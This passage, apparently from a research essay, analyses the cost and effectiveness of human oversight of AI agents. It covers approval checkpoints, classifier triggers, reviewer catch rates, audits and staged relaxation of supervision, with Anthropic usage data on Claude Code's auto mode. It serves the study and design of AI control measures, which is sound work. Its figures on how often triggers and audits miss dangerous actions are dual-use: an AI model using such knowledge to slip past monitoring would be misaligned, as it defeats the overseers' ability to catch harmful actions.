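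Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* adds affordances, meaning what the agent's design allows it to do, as a third factor alongside stakes and reversibility. An agent that keeps memories between sessions and freely combines tools can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed workflow. The more flexible agent may therefore need closer monitoring even when both take the same action.

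Official rules also tie oversight to risk and reversibility. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, organisations should define checkpoints for human approval, triggered by high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits the user has set. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the article doesn't require approval before every action, but that reviewing actions afterwards is insufficient if being unable to undo them leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

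In those cases they call for confirmation prompts, ways to undo actions where possible, and user-adjustable limits on automation. To reduce waiting, they propose pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval while the agent continues with the rest.

### What each escalation buys

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give an equation for the expected cost of completing one case, such as a purchase from order to payment. It has three parts:

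- the cost of an automatic decision × the number of decisions
- the extra cost of a human decision × the number of escalations
- the penalty for an error × the number of errors in decisions the agent made alone

Escalating less lowers the second part and raises the third.

Pal and Bhattacharya applied the equation's framework to a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. A simulated agent learned from the earliest 80% of cases. In the rest, it chose the step that had most often followed similar situations. It escalated if it had seen the situation fewer than 50 times, the sums were large, or it was too uncertain about the next step. They measured uncertainty in bits, where one bit corresponds to two equally likely next steps and two bits to four.

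| Uncertainty allowed | Human decisions per case | Accuracy of the agent's own decisions | Cases with no agent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 63.7% | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 61.5% | 45.2% |

Over 100 cases, loosening the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits saves 76 human decisions and adds six cases with an error. That is worthwhile only if preventing one faulty case justifies fewer than about 13 human decisions. Loosening the limit further to 2.25 bits is worthwhile only if preventing one justifies fewer than about eight.

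An agent can make most decisions alone and still need help with most cases. Across all the records, a limit of 1.5 bits would have left 53.3% of decisions to the agent, but only 7.1% of cases would have finished without an escalation. At 2 bits, these figures rise to 72.2% and 49.6%. The jump comes largely from 33 common situations, such as recording an invoice. In the test cases, these situations accounted for 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them. Improving the agent in a few common situations could therefore prevent more escalations than a general improvement would.

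This study counts any choice that differs from the original records as an "error", though such a choice may not be harmful or even wrong. The agent was also far cruder than a language model, so its accuracy is weak evidence about current agents. Finally, the study counts every human decision as correct, which Anthropic's experiment with testers gives good reason to doubt.

### Four arrangements compared

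The example company can include the reviewer's mistakes by adding the cost of reviews to the losses from every dangerous action that runs. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- The agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. Of all the actions, 8,000 are irreversible, including 20 of the dangerous ones.
- Each review or audit takes 30 seconds and costs $1.
- The trigger misses 10% of dangerous actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, whether or not they are reversible.
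- People who review flags, approve irreversible actions or carry out audits catch 70% of dangers, as the radiologists did when cancers were rare.
- Each dangerous action that runs costs $100,000, and the audit comes too late to reduce this.
- Interruptions, delays and wrongly rejected actions cost nothing, and the agents don't change their behaviour in response to supervision.

In the last arrangement, a person approves all 8,000 irreversible actions and reviews the flags, while the company audits 1% of everything else.

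| Arrangement | Hours a month | Dangerous actions let through | Irreversible ones among them | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision, perfect reviewer | 8,333 | 0 | 0 | $1.0 million |
| Full supervision, 13.6% catch rate | 8,333 | 86.4 | 17.3 | $9.6 million |
| Supervision by exception | 84 | 37 | 7.4 | $3.7 million |
| By exception, with mandatory approval and audit | 232 | 35.6 | 6 | $3.6 million |

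Mandatory approval takes 66 hours and stops only 1.4 more dangerous actions a month, because the trigger already flags 18 of the 20 irreversible ones. It is still worthwhile because it costs $7,900 and prevents $140,000 of damage. It also protects the company if the trigger is worse than expected. If the trigger missed 70% of the irreversible dangerous actions, roughly the rate in the AmPermBench test, mandatory approval would stop about ten more a month instead of 1.4.

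The audit takes the other 82 hours and would find a missed danger only about once every 18 months. If a year of audits found none, the rule of three would rule out a rate above about 36 missed dangers a month. The audit could therefore reveal a trigger that has failed badly, but could not confirm a miss rate of 10%.

The next table changes the base rate and keeps the other assumptions.

| Dangerous actions a month | Full supervision, perfect | Full supervision, 13.6% | By exception | With approval and audit |
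|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.0 million | $87.4 million | $37.0 million | $35.6 million |
| 100 | $1.0 million | $9.6 million | $3.7 million | $3.6 million |
| 10 | $1.0 million | $1.9 million | $380,000 | $384,000 |
| 1 | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | $47,000 | $63,000 |

Having an inattentive reviewer check every action is the most expensive arrangement, however often dangerous actions occur. Having a perfect reviewer check every action would be the cheapest above about 27 dangerous actions a month, but no company has such a reviewer. Adding mandatory approval and an audit pays for itself above about 13 dangerous actions a month. If irreversible actions cost more than the $100,000 average, as they probably do, these additions would pay for themselves at lower rates too.

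These results use a much higher catch rate for reviewers of flagged actions than for people who must approve every action. The next table uses the same catch rate throughout, again with 100 dangerous actions.

| Catch rate | Let through, full supervision | Let through, by exception | Let through, with approval and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 86.4 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 54 |
| 70% | 30 | 37 | 35.6 |
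| 90% | 10 | 19 | 17.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 8 |

If reviewers are equally alert under each arrangement, full supervision always lets through the fewest dangerous actions. But it prevents at most eight more than the mixed arrangement and costs $972,000 more in reviews, so the mixed arrangement has the lower total cost at every catch rate in the table. At a 70% catch rate, full supervision would become cheaper if the average loss exceeded about $174,000. This assumes that 52 people reading mostly harmless actions stay as alert as one or two people reading a selection.

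So supervision by exception is safer than approving everything only if it makes reviewers more attentive, by more than the break-even margin calculated earlier.

### Relaxing supervision as evidence accumulates

A company can begin by approving every action of a certain kind and stop once enough of them have turned out to be harmless. Under the escalation rule, approval is no longer worthwhile when the chance of danger falls below k/(cL). After n actions in which reviewers found no danger, the rule of three, corrected for the dangers they overlook, gives a 95% upper bound of 3/(nc). Setting the two equal gives

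n = 3L/k

The catch rate c cancels out because poor reviewers provide weaker evidence, but the company also loses less by doing without them. The table applies the formula to reviews that cost $1 each and treats the 8,000 irreversible actions a month as a single kind.

| Loss from one dangerous action | Clean actions needed | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 300 | 1 day |
| $10,000 | 30,000 | 4 months |
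| $100,000 | 300,000 | 3 years |
| $30 million | 90 million | 940 years |

The company can therefore relax approval of minor actions within days, but it can never collect enough clean actions to stop requiring approval for the most damaging ones. If it cared only about average cost, it could justify relaxing somewhat earlier, because the true rate is usually well below the upper bound.

A 95% bound of this kind doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. Calculating the chance that it is safe requires a prior belief about the system. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of that prior, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that part.

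Engineers working on self-driving cars use such methods to expand a system's freedom in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative estimate of the chance that the system will operate without failure for a limited future period. Safe operation in that period supports a larger next stage.

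By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge, an agent that has taken 9,000 clean actions has a 90% chance of taking another 1,000 clean ones. After 90,000, it has the same chance of taking another 10,000, so the stages could grow as the record does. Someone still has to check each stage before it counts as evidence. The company might approve every action at first, then a random half, then a random tenth, and go back to approving every action if it finds a dangerous one.

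When a company switches to a new model, most of this record no longer applies, and the same is true of audit results. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth when a self-driving car moves to new driving conditions. In its example, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old conditions could replace about 120 in the new ones. But the new conditions were easier, with 9% of scenarios adverse instead of 14%. A company has no similar assurance that a new model will be safer at its particular work.

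If the company adopted a new model every six months and restarted the count each time, it could collect at most 48,000 clean approvals of irreversible actions per model. By the formula, that would justify ending approval only where the loss is below $16,000. Nannini and colleagues explain that EU law has a related rule for high-risk systems, which requires a new assessment after a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

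### How people supervise agents in practice

People who use coding agents tend to relax their supervision over time. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

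Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, but there are other possible explanations. Someone who approves each step can reject a bad one without interrupting, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike the agent may leave before their 750th session. The interruptions also don't show that users were catching dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

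People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic advises regulators against requiring approval for every action, because it says this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits commercially from fewer approval prompts, but its advice is consistent with the testers' low catch rate.

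Auto mode seems to increase output. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests. This wasn't a randomised comparison, and the most productive developers may have been the quickest to adopt it. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This greatly reduces the attention users must give it, though some increase in the time between interruptions was inevitable once the program stopped asking for permission at each step.

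The users Vorwerck interviewed at three companies had settled on something close to the mixed policy. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Before auto mode existed, one of them had built a similar tool that approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto uses auto mode for most of his work, but checks each action by hand when the agent is changing cloud infrastructure or sending data to live services. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they don't show how most companies behave.

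Anthropic considers its classifier-based auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off permission checks altogether, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It therefore advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes by hand.
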